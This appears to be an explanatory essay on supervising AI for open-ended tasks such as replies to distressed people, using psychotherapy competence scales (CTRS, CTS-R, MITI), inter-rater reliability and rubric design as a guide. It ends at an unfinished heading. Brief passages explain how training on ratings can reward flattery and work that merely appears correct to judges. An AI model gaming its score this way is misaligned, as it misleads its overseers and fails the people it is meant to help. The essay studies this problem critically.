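# Supervising AI Without Ground Truth: Lessons from Rating Therapists' Competence

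## Background: ground truth, outcomes and ratings

Supervising an AI system means judging its work and acting on the judgement, for instance by correcting the work or training the system further. How hard this is depends on the task. Suppose a language model writes a mathematical proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The checker accepts or rejects the proof, and that settles whether it is correct. Now suppose the model is answering a woman who writes late at night that her husband has left, that she has stopped sleeping and that she sees no point in going to work. The model could offer sympathy, ask whether she is safe, suggest that she ring a friend or tell her to see a doctor. No program can check these replies as Lean checks a proof, and even an experienced counsellor could only give an opinion of them.

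The proof has a ground truth, which is a fact or result that settles whether the work was good, independent of anyone's rating. Replying to the woman is an open-ended task, with many acceptable answers and no mechanical check of which is best. Advice, teaching and much research judgement are also open-ended. For such tasks, developers rely instead on ratings from people (raters) or from another language model (a judge). Psychotherapy has had the same problem for decades. Experts score recordings of therapists at work, and researchers then compare the scores with how the patients fared.

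### What "no ground truth" can mean

AI researchers often use other terms for this. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) places tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks have clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the answers. For fuzzy tasks, it is harder to specify what makes an output good, and reasonable experts may differ. Fuzziness alone is not a serious problem. People easily recognise a photograph of a bus, though hardly anyone could write down exactly what makes it one. The paper reserves the label "hard to supervise" for tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. *Benchmarking Real Work*, an essay on testing AI capabilities, says a task can be fuzzy either because its goal is unclear or because, even with a clear goal, nobody can easily tell whether the work achieved it.

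Cleo Nardo (2026) argues in *9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks* that simply splitting tasks into easy and hard to verify is "like splitting birds into ravens and non-ravens", since the non-ravens have little in common. Nardo lists nine kinds of hard-to-verify task instead. Supervising by ratings is a narrower topic, so it is enough to divide tasks more coarsely, by why the ground truth is missing when someone needs it.

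Sometimes the outcome exists but comes late. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a novel diet, which takes a moment to propose and years to test on a general population. Forecasts also take time to check, and a manager can judge a strategy memo much better after six months than on the day it arrives. Griffin, in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that the most direct feedback is often the least safe. In a drug trial, for example, the patient may be dead by the time the results show that the drug fails. Safer tests, such as those in a petri dish, may not measure what people care about.

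Sometimes we can observe the outcome, but it is noisy because many things besides the work affect it. Griffin suggests that one could judge a document on company culture by its effect on profit, but profit also depends on prices, competitors and interest rates, so one company's accounts would be very weak evidence of the document's quality. The woman in the opening example may feel better in a month because the reply helped her, because her husband came back, or because low moods often lift.

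People also sometimes disagree about what counts as good. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) describe one such tension in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*. A chatbot that provides therapy without a licence acts unethically and illegally, but a user in distress may experience a stock disclaimer and a refusal to talk as another rejection. Two conscientious clinicians could know all the consequences of a reply and still disagree about whether it was the right one.

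Late outcomes can be dealt with by waiting, and noisy ones by collecting many cases, ideally with random assignment. Neither remedy settles a dispute over standards, which somebody has to decide or leave open. Jafari and colleagues observe that when human raters disagree in AI training, the standard response is to average their ratings, as if the disagreement were noise that more raters would cancel out. If the raters hold different views of good care, the average may describe a kind of care that none of them would recommend.

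Wei's essay proposes a "verifier's law", which says that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. It lists five properties that make a task verifiable: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the check tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked by degree. When people dispute the standards, they no longer agree on what a good solution is. Late outcomes make checking slow, and noisy outcomes track quality less closely. Some common tasks sort roughly as follows, though several of the placements are debatable.

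| Task | What could settle whether the work was good | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Proof in a formal language | A proof checker | Very little |
| Short computer program | Running it against tests | Tests that miss cases |
| Factual essay | Checking each statement against sources | Cost |
| Forecast | The event | Lateness |
| Strategy memo | Later results of the decision | Lateness and noise |
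| Tutoring | The pupil's later performance | Lateness and noise |
| Reply to a distressed person | How the person fares | Lateness, noise and some dispute over standards |
| Poem | Readers' opinions | Dispute over standards |
| Choice of research direction | Years of further research | Lateness, and for some questions no outcome ever |

A task can take a lot of work to check and still have a ground truth, as the factual essay does. A reader who replied to Nardo's post thought it important to separate such tasks from other hard-to-verify ones, and expected AI to automate them much sooner. A task's place in the table can also change. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) counts proofs among the tasks that are easy to check, but they are easy because proof assistants such as Lean exist. Wei argues more generally that work done beforehand can make checking easier. An answer key makes it trivial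 to mark a competition problem, and a good set of test cases does much the same for a program. A scale for rating therapy sessions is an attempt at an answer key for conversation. To find out whether that key is right, one needs to know what happens in therapy and how its results are measured.

### How therapy runs, and how researchers measure it

A course of cognitive behavioural therapy, a treatment that works on the links between a person's thoughts, behaviour and mood, usually takes six to twenty weekly sessions of up to an hour. At the start, the therapist asks about the problem and agrees goals with the patient. In later sessions, they tend to review the week, set an agenda, work on one or two difficulties, and choose something for the patient to try at home. Sessions are private, so anyone else who wants to judge the therapist needs a recording, which the therapist makes with the patient's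 consent. A rater listens to the recording and scores it using a scale and a scoring manual. Power, Noble and colleagues (2022), in *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes*, distinguish adherence from competence, either of which a rater may be asked to score. Adherence is the extent to which the therapist uses the methods that the treatment prescribes. Competence is the knowledge and skill with which the therapist uses them, and how well they suit the situation. A therapist who works through every prescribed technique while the patient is in tears about something else shows high adherence but low competence. Power and colleagues' gold standard is regular rating on a validated scale, by more than one rater, of sessions drawn at random from the different phases of the therapy.

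The outcome is what happens to the patient, and researchers commonly measure it with a symptom questionnaire before treatment and again at the end. For depression they often use the PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire-9), which asks how often, over the past two weeks, nine problems such as poor sleep or low mood have bothered the patient. Each answer scores from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), for a total of 0 to 27. A patient who starts at 17 and finishes at 8 has improved by nine points. To compare patients fairly, researchers usually adjust the final score for the starting score, since someone who begins at 6 has little room to improve. The questionnaire relies on what patients report about themselves, and psychiatry has no blood test to check it against. Jafari and colleagues note that clinicians rarely treat it as definitive on its own. But the score does not come from the person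 who rated the session, and that independence is what matters for testing ratings. The change in score also covers the whole course of treatment, whereas a rating usually covers a single session, so a nine-point improvement over sixteen sessions does not show which of them helped.

### How a model learns from a score

A language model does not store one fixed answer to each prompt. It assigns probabilities to possible replies and draws one of them. In reinforcement learning, the training software draws several replies to the same prompt and a scorer gives each a number. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour, so that replies with higher scores become more probable. Say four replies score 2, 4, 5 and 5. Their average is 4. One common method makes the two replies above the average likelier and the one below it less likely, and leaves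 the remaining reply roughly where it was. The software then moves on to other prompts and repeats the procedure, often for thousands of steps. In symbols, training looks for the parameters θ that make

J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ]

as large as possible, where x is a prompt, y is a reply drawn from the model with parameters θ, r(x, y) is the score of that reply, and E stands for the average over prompts and replies. Developers often subtract a penalty to stop the model from drifting too far from where it started.

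For a program, r can be the share of tests that it passes. For an open-ended task, r has to come from another source. In the method that Jafari and colleagues outline, human annotators compare pairs of replies and say which they prefer, and developers train a second model to predict those preferences. The second model's predictions serve as r, and a model used this way is called a reward model. A judge working through a rubric (a written list of criteria, often weighted) can also provide r.

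The formula has no term for the person the reply was supposed to help. Training encourages whatever raises r, which may include flattery, and does nothing to encourage a kind of tact that makes no difference to r. Raising the score without raising the quality it stands for is called reward hacking. Interviewees in Epoch AI's *state of rl envs*, a survey of the tasks on which developers train models, consistently named robustness against reward hacking as a key mark of a task's quality.

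### Reliability and validity

A score can be good in one respect and nearly worthless in another. If a school grades essays by counting words, the grade has almost perfect reliability, which is the extent to which repeated or independent ratings of the same work agree, because two teachers, or one teacher counting twice, will get the same number. The grade has very little validity, the extent to which a rating measures what it is meant to measure, because a long essay can be muddled and a short one excellent. The word count is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality that the school wants. It may have been a tolerable proxy before the pupils heard about it, if the more motivated ones tended to write more, but once pupils know the rule they will pad their essays.

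Researchers often express reliability as an intraclass correlation (ICC), on which 1 means perfect agreement. They can calculate it from the ratings alone. To assess validity, they have to compare the ratings with something else, which in therapy is mainly the patient's outcome. Random ratings cannot be valid, so validity requires some reliability, but raters can agree closely and all be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues note that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, until the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to give it up. If a panel of those physicists had rated papers on the aether in 1880, their ratings might well have had a very high ICC despite resting on a false theory.

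According to Power and colleagues, some psychotherapy studies from the 1980s and 1990s used proxies for adherence or competence instead of rating them on a validated scale. One proxy was the number of times a therapist offered a particular kind of interpretation. Raters can easily agree on such a count, but it doesn't measure whether the interpretations were any good.

### Why compare AI with therapy, and where the comparison strains

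Most open-ended AI work has many ratings but hardly any outcomes to check them against. Therapy is unusual in having both for the same piece of work. It also resembles what people now ask of chatbots, in that one party to a private conversation needs help and may be poorly placed to judge its quality. Trained experts rate the conversation, and weeks or months later a questionnaire roughly measures whether the patient is better. Researchers have therefore been able to test whether good ratings go with good outcomes, and they have mostly found a weak link.

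Clinicians can draw on posture, tone of voice and a long acquaintance with the patient, while a language model, as Jafari and colleagues stress, usually has only isolated text. A trainee therapist's rater is normally more experienced than the trainee, but an AI system's supervisor may not have that advantage for long. This worry motivates research on scalable oversight, which LessWrong's *Scalable Oversight* page defines as the problem of supervising AI outputs reliably even as the systems become smarter than humans.

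The largest difference between rating therapists and rating models is how the scores are used. A therapist in training may receive a few dozen ratings in a year, usually with comments, and will ignore some of them. Power and colleagues mention clinical courses on which trainees must demonstrate adherence and competence in order to qualify, and some trainees no doubt learn what the examiners like. But trainees also have reasons to want their patients to recover that have nothing to do with the examiners. Developers adjust a language model over thousands of steps, each time in roughly the direction that would have raised its score. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human feedback therefore pushes a model towards work that appears correct to its judges. The clinical evidence on ratings comes from therapists, who are under much less pressure and have mostly not been trying to maximise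 their scores. If a scale predicts outcomes only weakly for them, there is little reason to expect it to do better as the reward for a model, and some reason to expect it to do worse.

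## Deciding what to rate and writing the scale

Anyone who writes a rating scale has to decide whether raters should score adherence, competence or both. Waltz, Addis and colleagues, in *Testing the integrity of a psychotherapy protocol* (1993), argued that therapy trials should check both. If a trial finds that a new treatment does no better than a waiting list, the treatment may be ineffective, but the therapists may also have strayed from it or delivered it poorly. Researchers need both ratings to distinguish between these explanations. Fairburn and Cooper (2011), in *Therapist competence, therapy quality, and therapist training*, draw a parallel with surgery, where adherence would mean choosing the right operation and competence performing it skilfully.

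### Methods to use and methods to avoid

An adherence scale is basically a list of methods that the therapist should use (prescribed) or avoid (proscribed). Homework, for example, is prescribed in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). Proscriptions keep the treatments in a trial distinct, since comparing two therapies means little if the therapists in both groups do much the same things.

Prohibitions can also protect the patient. Young and Beck (1980), in their *Cognitive Therapy Scale Rating Manual*, warn therapists against "clairvoyance", which means supplying a thought that the patient has not mentioned. In their example, a patient walks into a bowling alley and wants to run away. One therapist guesses that the patient dislikes bowling alone, and gets a half-hearted "maybe". Another asks the patient to close their eyes and imagine arriving, and learns that the patient expects everyone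 to laugh at how badly they play. Young and Beck let a therapist offer several plausible thoughts, as in a multiple-choice question, when other methods have failed, so a rater applying this prohibition still has to use judgment.

Coughtrey, Bennett and colleagues (2024), in *Mental healthcare in paediatric epilepsy clinics*, measured adherence. They trained 21 people, including epilepsy nurses and assistant psychologists, to give CBT by telephone to 166 young people with epilepsy. Flowcharts set out which topic should follow which, and the researchers compared each of 2,269 sessions with the one before it. About 91% had the expected content. The rule was lenient, since a session counted if any part of its topic matched the flowchart. The researchers took each session's content from the therapists' own records, which agreed with the recordings in 92% of the 251 sessions they checked. They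 rated competence separately. In their view, a therapist who keeps using a recommended procedure after weekly questionnaires show that it isn't working is not delivering the treatment with integrity.

Therapists often change a protocol, so whoever writes an adherence scale must decide which changes count against them. Wiltsey Stirman, Gutner and colleagues (2015), in *Relationships between clinician-level attributes and fidelity-consistent and fidelity-inconsistent modifications*, accept changes that leave the core of the treatment intact, such as simplifying a worksheet or adding sessions. They count dropping a component, loosening the structure of sessions or mixing in techniques from outside the approach as breaches. They interviewed 77 clinicians two years after CBT training. Those who had reached the required standard of skill were more likely to report breaches, though the researchers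 had expected fewer from them. Skilled therapists may feel freer to improvise, or they may just be better at noticing when they have departed from the protocol.

For everyday practice, Fairburn and Cooper would drop the distinction and ask only whether the therapist did the right things well. But a supervisor still needs it to tell a trainee what to change, because a trainee who forgets to set homework needs different advice from one who sets it badly.

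### The Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale

The best-known scale for CBT is the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS), which has an accompanying manual by Young and Beck. The Beck Institute's 2021 version has 11 items, each scored from 0 to 6, for a maximum of 66. It gives descriptions, called anchors, of what earns a 0, 2, 4 or 6 on each item, and raters use the odd numbers for sessions that fall in between. The anchors for 0 and 6, in shortened form, are as follows.

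| Item | What earns 0 | What earns 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | No agenda | Suitable problems for the time available, put in order of priority and then followed |
| Feedback | Never asks how the patient understands or finds the session | Draws out and responds to spoken and unspoken reactions throughout |
| Understanding | Repeatedly misses what the patient plainly says | Grasps the patient's view thoroughly and conveys it |
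| Interpersonal effectiveness | Hostile, demeaning or otherwise destructive | Warmth, concern and confidence at the right level for this patient |
| Collaboration | No attempt to work together | Patient takes an active part, as in a team |
| Pacing and use of time | Aimless session | Tactfully limits side issues, at a pace that suits the patient |
| Guided discovery | Debates, lectures or cross-examines | Helps the patient reach their own conclusions |
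| Key cognitions or behaviours | Seeks no specific thoughts or behaviours | Focuses on the ones most relevant to the problem |
| Strategy for change | Chooses no CBT techniques | Consistent, very promising plan with the best-suited techniques |
| Application of techniques | Applies no CBT techniques | Applies them with great skill and resource |
| Homework | Sets no relevant homework | Reviews the last task and tailors the next one |

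The meaning of a zero varies by item. For the agenda and homework, it means the therapist left something out, which is a failure of adherence. For understanding and interpersonal effectiveness, it means the therapist did something badly, perhaps harmfully. High scores on nearly every item depend on competence, especially on how well the therapist's choices fit the patient.

The item on guided discovery shows how the anchors work. Guided discovery means using questions, rather than argument, to help patients see their situation differently. A session scores 0 if the therapist relies mainly on debate, persuasion or lecturing and seems to force a point of view on the patient. It scores 2 if the therapist relies too heavily on persuasion but is supportive enough that the patient does not seem to feel attacked. It scores 4 if the therapist mostly helps the patient find new perspectives by examining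 evidence, considering alternatives or weighing advantages and disadvantages. It scores 6 if the therapist is especially adept at this and strikes an excellent balance between questions and other interventions.

Young and Beck illustrate the good version with a woman on a diet who says she has no self-control because she accepted some candy. Her therapist asks how often she gave in that week and how often she resisted. She says she resisted about 100 times for each time she gave in. When the therapist asks whether one lapse makes her completely weak, she says she guesses not. In the bad version, a student claims to be stupid. The therapist replies that depressed people find it hard to study, that the student did well until a bereavement, and that the student is probably exaggerating. All of this may be true, but Young and Beck compare the therapist's manner to that of a high-pressure salesman.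 They admit that the line between guiding and persuading is fine, and tell raters to judge by whether the therapist seems to be collaborating or arguing.

Their instructions for two other items separate the choice of treatment from how well it is delivered, which raters might easily confuse. Raters should score the strategy for change without considering how well the therapist carried it out, and score the application of techniques without considering whether they were the right techniques. For both items, they should also ignore whether the patient changed. This last instruction is especially important if the ratings will later be tested against outcomes. If raters gave extra marks whenever a patient seemed better, the scores might predict recovery partly because the raters had already seen some of it.

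Young and Beck worry most about the halo effect, in which a rater who thinks a therapist is good marks every item high. They suggest that raters list good and bad points as they listen, and urge them to follow the anchors even when the score does not match their gut feeling.

### The revised scale

The *Manual of the Revised Cognitive Therapy Scale (CTS-R)* (James, Blackburn and Reichelt, 2001) describes a British revision with 12 items and a maximum score of 72. The revision adds items on drawing out emotions and on identifying the behaviours that keep a problem going. It also has rules against giving credit twice. For example, collaboration while setting the agenda and a review of last week's homework both count only under the agenda item.

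The larger change ties each point on the scale to a stage of expertise, from incompetent through novice, advanced beginner, competent and proficient to expert. James and colleagues describe a novice as someone who adheres rigidly to taught rules and cannot take account of the situation, and an expert as someone who no longer uses rules. So a therapist who follows every instruction without judgement belongs near the bottom of the scale. The top marks are for very effective therapists, particularly those who cope with an aggressive or avoidant patient.

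The CTS-R still combines adherence and competence in one number. The rating form, *Cognitive Therapy Scale – Revised* (Blackburn, James and colleagues, 2001), defines 0 as non-adherence and 6 as adherence with very high skill. A therapist who barely touched on homework and one who spent ten minutes setting an unsuitable task might both get a 2. Researchers then tend to report the total as a measure of both adherence and competence. In *A quantitative process evaluation of a feasibility randomised controlled trial*, Harrison, Zaremba and colleagues (2025) rated sessions from a treatment for people with type 1 diabetes and disordered eating. They concluded from a mean of 3.81 per item that the therapy showed "competent adherence to CBT".

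The two manuals also differ on what good questioning is. In an exchange that Young and Beck offer as a model, the therapist asks the dieter whether one lapse makes her completely weak. James and colleagues call a question bad if it leads the patient to a predetermined conclusion, and this one arguably does, since it has only one sensible answer.

### Pass marks

Wiltsey Stirman and colleagues describe a total score of at least 40 on the CTRS as the convention for clinical trials of CBT. That is about 3.6 per item, between "satisfactory" and "good" in the scale's general wording. On the CTS-R, James and colleagues report that their centre in Newcastle required 36 of 72, an average of 3 per item. Coughtrey and colleagues use the same 50% threshold but also require at least 2 on every item, and they call this the national standard.

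Setting a minimum for each item can change whether a therapist passes. Without one, a therapist who scored 4 on ten CTRS items and 0 for interpersonal effectiveness would reach 40 and pass, despite seeming hostile or destructive. Harrison and colleagues' data contain a milder case. They required a mean of 3, and 13 of their 15 rated sessions met it. One of the 13 averaged 3.75 but had a 1 on one item, so it would have failed under Coughtrey and colleagues' rule.

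It is hard to say what justifies any of these numbers. Harrison and colleagues chose 3 because the scale labels it the lowest competent score, but the people who wrote the scale had to decide where to put that label. Fairburn and Cooper observed in 2011 that no one had shown the thresholds to be the right ones for judging whether a session was good enough. To show this, researchers would need to find that patients do noticeably better when their therapists score above the threshold. In Coughtrey and colleagues' study, all 251 rated sessions passed, and the lowest scored exactly 50%. The training may have been excellent or the threshold may have been low, and researchers can't tell which from the scores. A shared convention is still useful because it lets readers compare trials, and examiners need some pass mark.

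### Counting behaviours, naming the disorder, or using fewer items

Some scales have raters count what the therapist does. In motivational interviewing, a counsellor helps people who are unsure about a change, such as drinking less, to voice their own reasons for it. Under Moyers, Manuel and Ernst's manual for the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI) code (2014), raters usually listen to about 20 minutes of a session and count the counsellor's questions and reflections, which are statements that give back what the client has said. If a client says his wife keeps complaining about his drinking, "your wife is worried" is a simple reflection, while "you're tired of being told what to do" is a complex one because it adds meaning. Raters also count prohibited behaviours, such as confronting the client, and give overall scores from 1 to 5 for qualities such as empathy and partnership.

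A counsellor who asked 12 questions and made 24 reflections, 12 of them complex, would average two reflections per question, and half the reflections would be complex. The manual classes both figures as good, though it says these thresholds rest on expert opinion. Trainees can see from the counts exactly what to do more of, but a counsellor can double the number of reflections just by repeating the client's words. The rater can use the global scores to mark such a session down.

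Fairburn and Cooper complain that the CTRS and CTS-R leave out what matters most, the procedures specific to each disorder. Many researchers think these procedures produce most of the benefit. The scales' items cover features common to nearly all CBT, so they measure a style of running sessions. In social anxiety, for instance, people often protect themselves with safety behaviours. These reduce distress at the time but can keep the problem going, because the person never finds out what would have happened without them. James and colleagues list over-rehearsing, avoiding eye contact and going over conversations afterwards. The CTS-R has one general item on identifying such behaviours. A scale written for social anxiety can have raters check whether the therapist found these particular habits and helped the patient try going without them.

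Fairburn and Cooper report that David Clark and colleagues developed and validated such a scale, in German, by adapting the CTRS. Gutermann, Schreiber and colleagues (2015) went further in *Therapeutic adherence and competence scales for Developmentally Adapted Cognitive Processing Therapy*, writing separate adherence and competence scales for a treatment for traumatised adolescents. Two raters tested them on 30 randomly chosen sessions. The drawback is that each treatment then needs its own scale, manual and evidence, and scores can no longer be compared across treatments.

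Alfonsson, Karvelas and colleagues (2022), in *A new short version of the Cognitive Therapy Scale Revised (CTSR-4)*, instead merged the 12 items of the CTS-R into four (structure, therapeutic relation, conceptual integration and therapeutic change). They took five minutes from the start, middle and end of 50 sessions that experts had already rated in full, and had four experienced therapists rate the 15-minute extracts. Each therapist's agreement with the experts (the ICC) ranged from 0.71 to 0.88 on individual items and from 0.83 to 0.93 on the total score.

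A quarter of an hour and four numbers can reproduce a full rating remarkably well, partly because scores on the 12 original items tend to rise and fall together. Either therapists who are good at one thing are usually good at the rest, or raters let a general impression influence every score. Alfonsson and colleagues say that nobody knows which. The sample was also narrow, with only six therapists and no item given a score of 6. Agreement with the longer scale shows that the short one measures much the same thing, but not what that thing is. The study could not test whether either scale predicted how patients fared.

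### Writing rubrics for AI

AI developers tend to prefer yes-or-no criteria, and one recent clinical scale comes close to that approach. *Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale-Revised* (Miller, 2022) turns the 11 CTRS items largely into checklists, each scored from 0 to 3. For the agenda item, raters tick whether the therapist linked back to the previous session, asked about events since then, reviewed the patient's action plan, checked the patient's mood and identified specific goals. The therapist scores 0 for no ticks, 1 for some and 2 for all five. To score 3, the therapist must also set priorities and keep to them. The pass mark is 22 out of 33.

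A checklist leaves raters less room to disagree, but its rules can be crude. Four ticks for the agenda score no higher than one tick. A session of 58 minutes can't score above 2 for pacing, because a 3 requires between 45 and 55 minutes. The accompanying guidance recommends that therapists keep the checklist beside them during sessions. That may well help beginners, but it also means that therapists are working from the criteria used to assess them.

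OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), a test of how well language models answer health questions, takes the checklist further. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each of its 5,000 conversations. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things a reply should not do. A judge decides whether the reply meets each criterion, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible. In RubricHub (2026), a dataset of roughly 110,000 rubrics, language models write the criteria as well. The method combines drafts from several models and then makes the criteria more demanding, so that they separate excellent replies from good ones.

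HealthBench's rubrics capture some competence, although they are laid out like a measure of adherence. Each criterion describes a prescribed or proscribed step, and the judge only records whether the step is there. But a physician writes the criteria after reading the particular conversation, whereas the CTRS has the same 11 items for every patient. If a user mentions that she is pregnant, the physician can add a criterion about which painkillers to avoid. A therapist has to do this kind of tailoring during the session. In HealthBench the physician has already built it into the criteria, so a reply that meets them is also suited to the user. Some criteria also assess competence directly, for example by requiring that the reply suit the user's level of medical knowledge. The judge then has to make much the same judgement as a CTRS rater, but has to answer yes or no.

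This works only when the writer can anticipate the situation being rated. HealthBench scores a single reply to a conversation whose earlier turns are fixed. In therapy, what the therapist should say late in a session depends on what the patient has just said, so no one can write that criterion in advance. For a long conversation, a general item with anchors may work better, even if raters agree on it less often.

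### An example: advice about phone calls

Suppose a lettings agent, four months into his job, writes to an AI assistant. He lets his phone ring out and then replies by email, and his manager has noticed. Lately he has been writing a script before each call, but he rehearses it for half an hour and feels worse by the time he dials. He has to ring a landlord at ten tomorrow. The assistant's developer has a rubric for questions about fear of the phone, written without this user in mind.

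In what might be called the complete reply, the assistant reassures him that many people dislike the phone and explains that avoiding calls keeps him afraid of them. It sets out a six-week ladder of practice calls, from the speaking clock up to difficult clients. It advises him to write out what he will say and rehearse it until he feels confident, and to see a doctor if the problem persists.

In the tailored reply, the assistant gives the same reassurance and explanation more briefly, then suggests that the rehearsing may have become part of the problem. It says he could ring someone easy that afternoon, perhaps a supplier, and ring the landlord the next day with only a one-line note of what the call is for. Afterwards he could compare what he had feared with what happened. The assistant also mentions seeing a doctor if a few weeks of this make no difference.

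| Criterion | Points | Complete reply | Tailored reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassures the user that the difficulty is common | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Explains how avoidance keeps the fear going | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Suggests starting with easier calls | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Suggests writing and rehearsing a script | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Mentions where to get further help | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Recommends replacing calls with email | −5 | 0 | 0 |
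| **Adherence, out of 10** | | **10** | **8** |
| **Competence, from 0 to 6** | | **2** | **5** |

The competence scores use the CTS-R's wording, in which 2 means some competence with numerous problems and 5 means very good work with minimal problems. Another rater might score either reply a point higher or lower, but would probably rank them in the same order. The complete reply offers him nothing useful for ten o'clock tomorrow. Worse, it gets two of its points by recommending more of the rehearsal that he has just said is making him feel worse. James and colleagues list over-rehearsing as a safety behaviour.

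Still, a reply should not get credit just for leaving out whatever the user might not enjoy. Wade and Waller (2025), in *Ten generic competences to improve outcomes of cognitive behaviour therapy*, favour adapting a protocol over following it rigidly, but they think therapists more often err by rejecting protocols altogether and trusting their own impressions. They add that therapists tend to avoid the techniques that make them anxious. Dropping the script is competent in the lettings agent's case because he has given a reason to drop it. If the assistant left out the practice calls and offered only sympathy, he might find it very understanding, but he would go on avoiding the phone.

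The developer could replace the script criterion with two points for recognising that rehearsal has made things worse. The tailored reply would then score 10, but the complete reply would still score 8. Adding a proscription that takes off five points for recommending more rehearsal would lower the complete reply's score to 3. Both changes work only for this user. The developer would have to restore the original criterion for a colleague who never prepares and freezes when someone answers.

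## Measuring agreement between raters and deciding how much to sample

A scale with careful anchors is of little use if the score depends mainly on who applies it. Anyone who acts on ratings therefore needs to know how much of a score comes from the session and how much from the rater. They also need to know how well one session represents a therapist's other sessions, since the therapist might do much better or worse with another patient on another day.

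### What an intraclass correlation measures

Suppose several raters score the same 50 sessions. Their scores will vary partly because some sessions are better than others, and partly because some raters are stricter than others. There will also be a remainder, which covers everything from a rater's dislike of one therapist's manner to plain tiredness. The ICC is the share of the total variance (a standard measure of spread) that comes from real differences between the sessions:

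ICC = S / (S + L + E)

Here S is the variance between sessions, L is the variance due to raters' strictness or leniency, and E is the remainder. If S is 6, L is 1 and E is 3, the ICC for a single rater is 6/10, or 0.6. If three raters score every session and researchers use the average, the raters' errors partly cancel, and L and E shrink to a third. The ICC is then 6/(6 + 4/3), or about 0.82, although none of the raters has improved. Researchers report both figures, usually as ICC(2,1) for one rater and ICC(2,k) for the average of k raters. A reader who misses the label can easily conclude that one team of raters is much better than another.

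The ICC also depends on which sessions the raters score. If the therapists were all about equally good, S might be 1 instead of 6, and the ICC would fall to 0.2 even though the raters disagreed no more than before. Some versions of the ICC leave out L, because a rater who always marks five points low still puts the sessions in the right order. Leaving out L is reasonable for ranking therapists but not when there is a pass mark, since a strict rater will fail people whom a lenient one would pass.

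### How well raters of therapy agree

By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor, 0.40 to 0.59 is fair, 0.60 to 0.74 is good and anything higher is excellent. In the original study of the CTRS, Vallis, Shaw and Dobson (1986) found an ICC of 0.59 for a single rater. The consultants in Wiltsey Stirman and colleagues' training programme for adult CBT had practised on a standard set of recordings, and met every month to rate a session and discuss it. On 15 sessions they all rated, their ICC was 0.61. Yet for 14 of those sessions (93%), they agreed on whether the therapist had reached the pass mark of 40.

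Raters can give different scores and still agree on who passes. Two raters who give a session 46 and 56 disagree by ten points, but both pass it. The 93% agreement would be less impressive if most of the therapists scored far from the pass mark of 40. Raters are likely to disagree more often about whether to pass therapists near that mark, and a second opinion is most useful for those therapists.

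Nobody can observe a therapist's true score, so Dunn, Darnell and colleagues (2014), in *Should We Trust our Judgments about the Proficiency of Motivational Interviewing Counselors?*, simulated 10,000 counsellors with known ratios of reflections to questions. They added rating error and applied the expert pass mark of one reflection per question. With a reliability of 0.50, 11% of the counsellors passed when they should have failed, and 3% failed when they should have passed. With a reliability of 0.90, these errors fell to 4% and 2%. The balance between the two errors depends on where the pass mark lies within the group's scores, and examiners can move the mark if one error is more harmful than the other. Dunn and colleagues also advise giving less weight to an unreliable score that falls close to the pass mark.

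The ICC for competence ratings averages 0.82 across 20 studies, but it ranges from 0.42 to 0.97 even among results for the CTRS and its variants. Differences in training may explain some of this variation. In *Competence Ratings in Psychotherapy Training*, Paunov, Weck and colleagues (2024) had six raters each score 359 videos of students conducting 20-minute role plays with people acting depressed. Two raters were CBT therapists with 14 and 8 years of practice, and four were final-year psychology students. The therapists and one pair of student raters met regularly with a supervisor to discuss their ratings, while the other pair met regularly without one.

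| Pair of raters | Opening workshop | ICC for CBT competence (average of the pair) | ICC for empathy (average of the pair) | Mean competence score, 0 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced therapists | 10 hours | 0.72 | 0.67 | 2.68 |
| Students with a supervisor | 5 hours | 0.78 | 0.67 | 2.69 |
| Students without a supervisor | 2.5 hours | 0.66 | 0.39 | 3.42 |

The supervised students agreed with each other at least as well as the therapists did on CBT competence, and the ICC between the two pairs' average scores was 0.86. The unsupervised students gave much higher scores. If the pass mark were 3 per item, they would pass the average performance, while the other two pairs would fail it. Their agreement with each other also declined as they worked through the videos. The therapists' agreement improved for about 140 videos and then fell, so even experienced raters need checking throughout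 a project.

However, each row of the table describes only two people, and the 95% confidence interval for the therapists' 0.72 runs from 0.13 to 0.88. Paunov and colleagues can't rule out that the unsupervised pair happened to be lenient, and that pair also had the shortest workshop. The results do suggest that clinical experience can't replace training in the scale, at least for short role plays with a set task.

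### What more raters can do

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k raters, where r is the reliability of one:

r(k) = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If one rater's reliability is 0.59, as in the original CTRS study, the average of three raters has a reliability of 1.77/2.18, or about 0.81. The formula also works backwards. In Paunov and colleagues' study, the average of two therapists' ratings had a reliability of 0.72, which implies about 0.56 for one therapist, roughly the same as for the raters of 1986.

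Many researchers treat a reliability of 0.80 as the minimum for an important decision. If one rater's reliability is 0.25, reaching 0.80 requires averaging the scores of twelve raters. That is expensive, and the calculation assumes that the raters' errors are random and independent. If all twelve learned from the same trainer to overvalue a tidy agenda, averaging their scores won't reduce that error, and the formula doesn't account for it.

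Averaging ratings also does not resolve a dispute over standards. With enough raters the average will be stable, but a panel with more members from one school of thought would produce a different average.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

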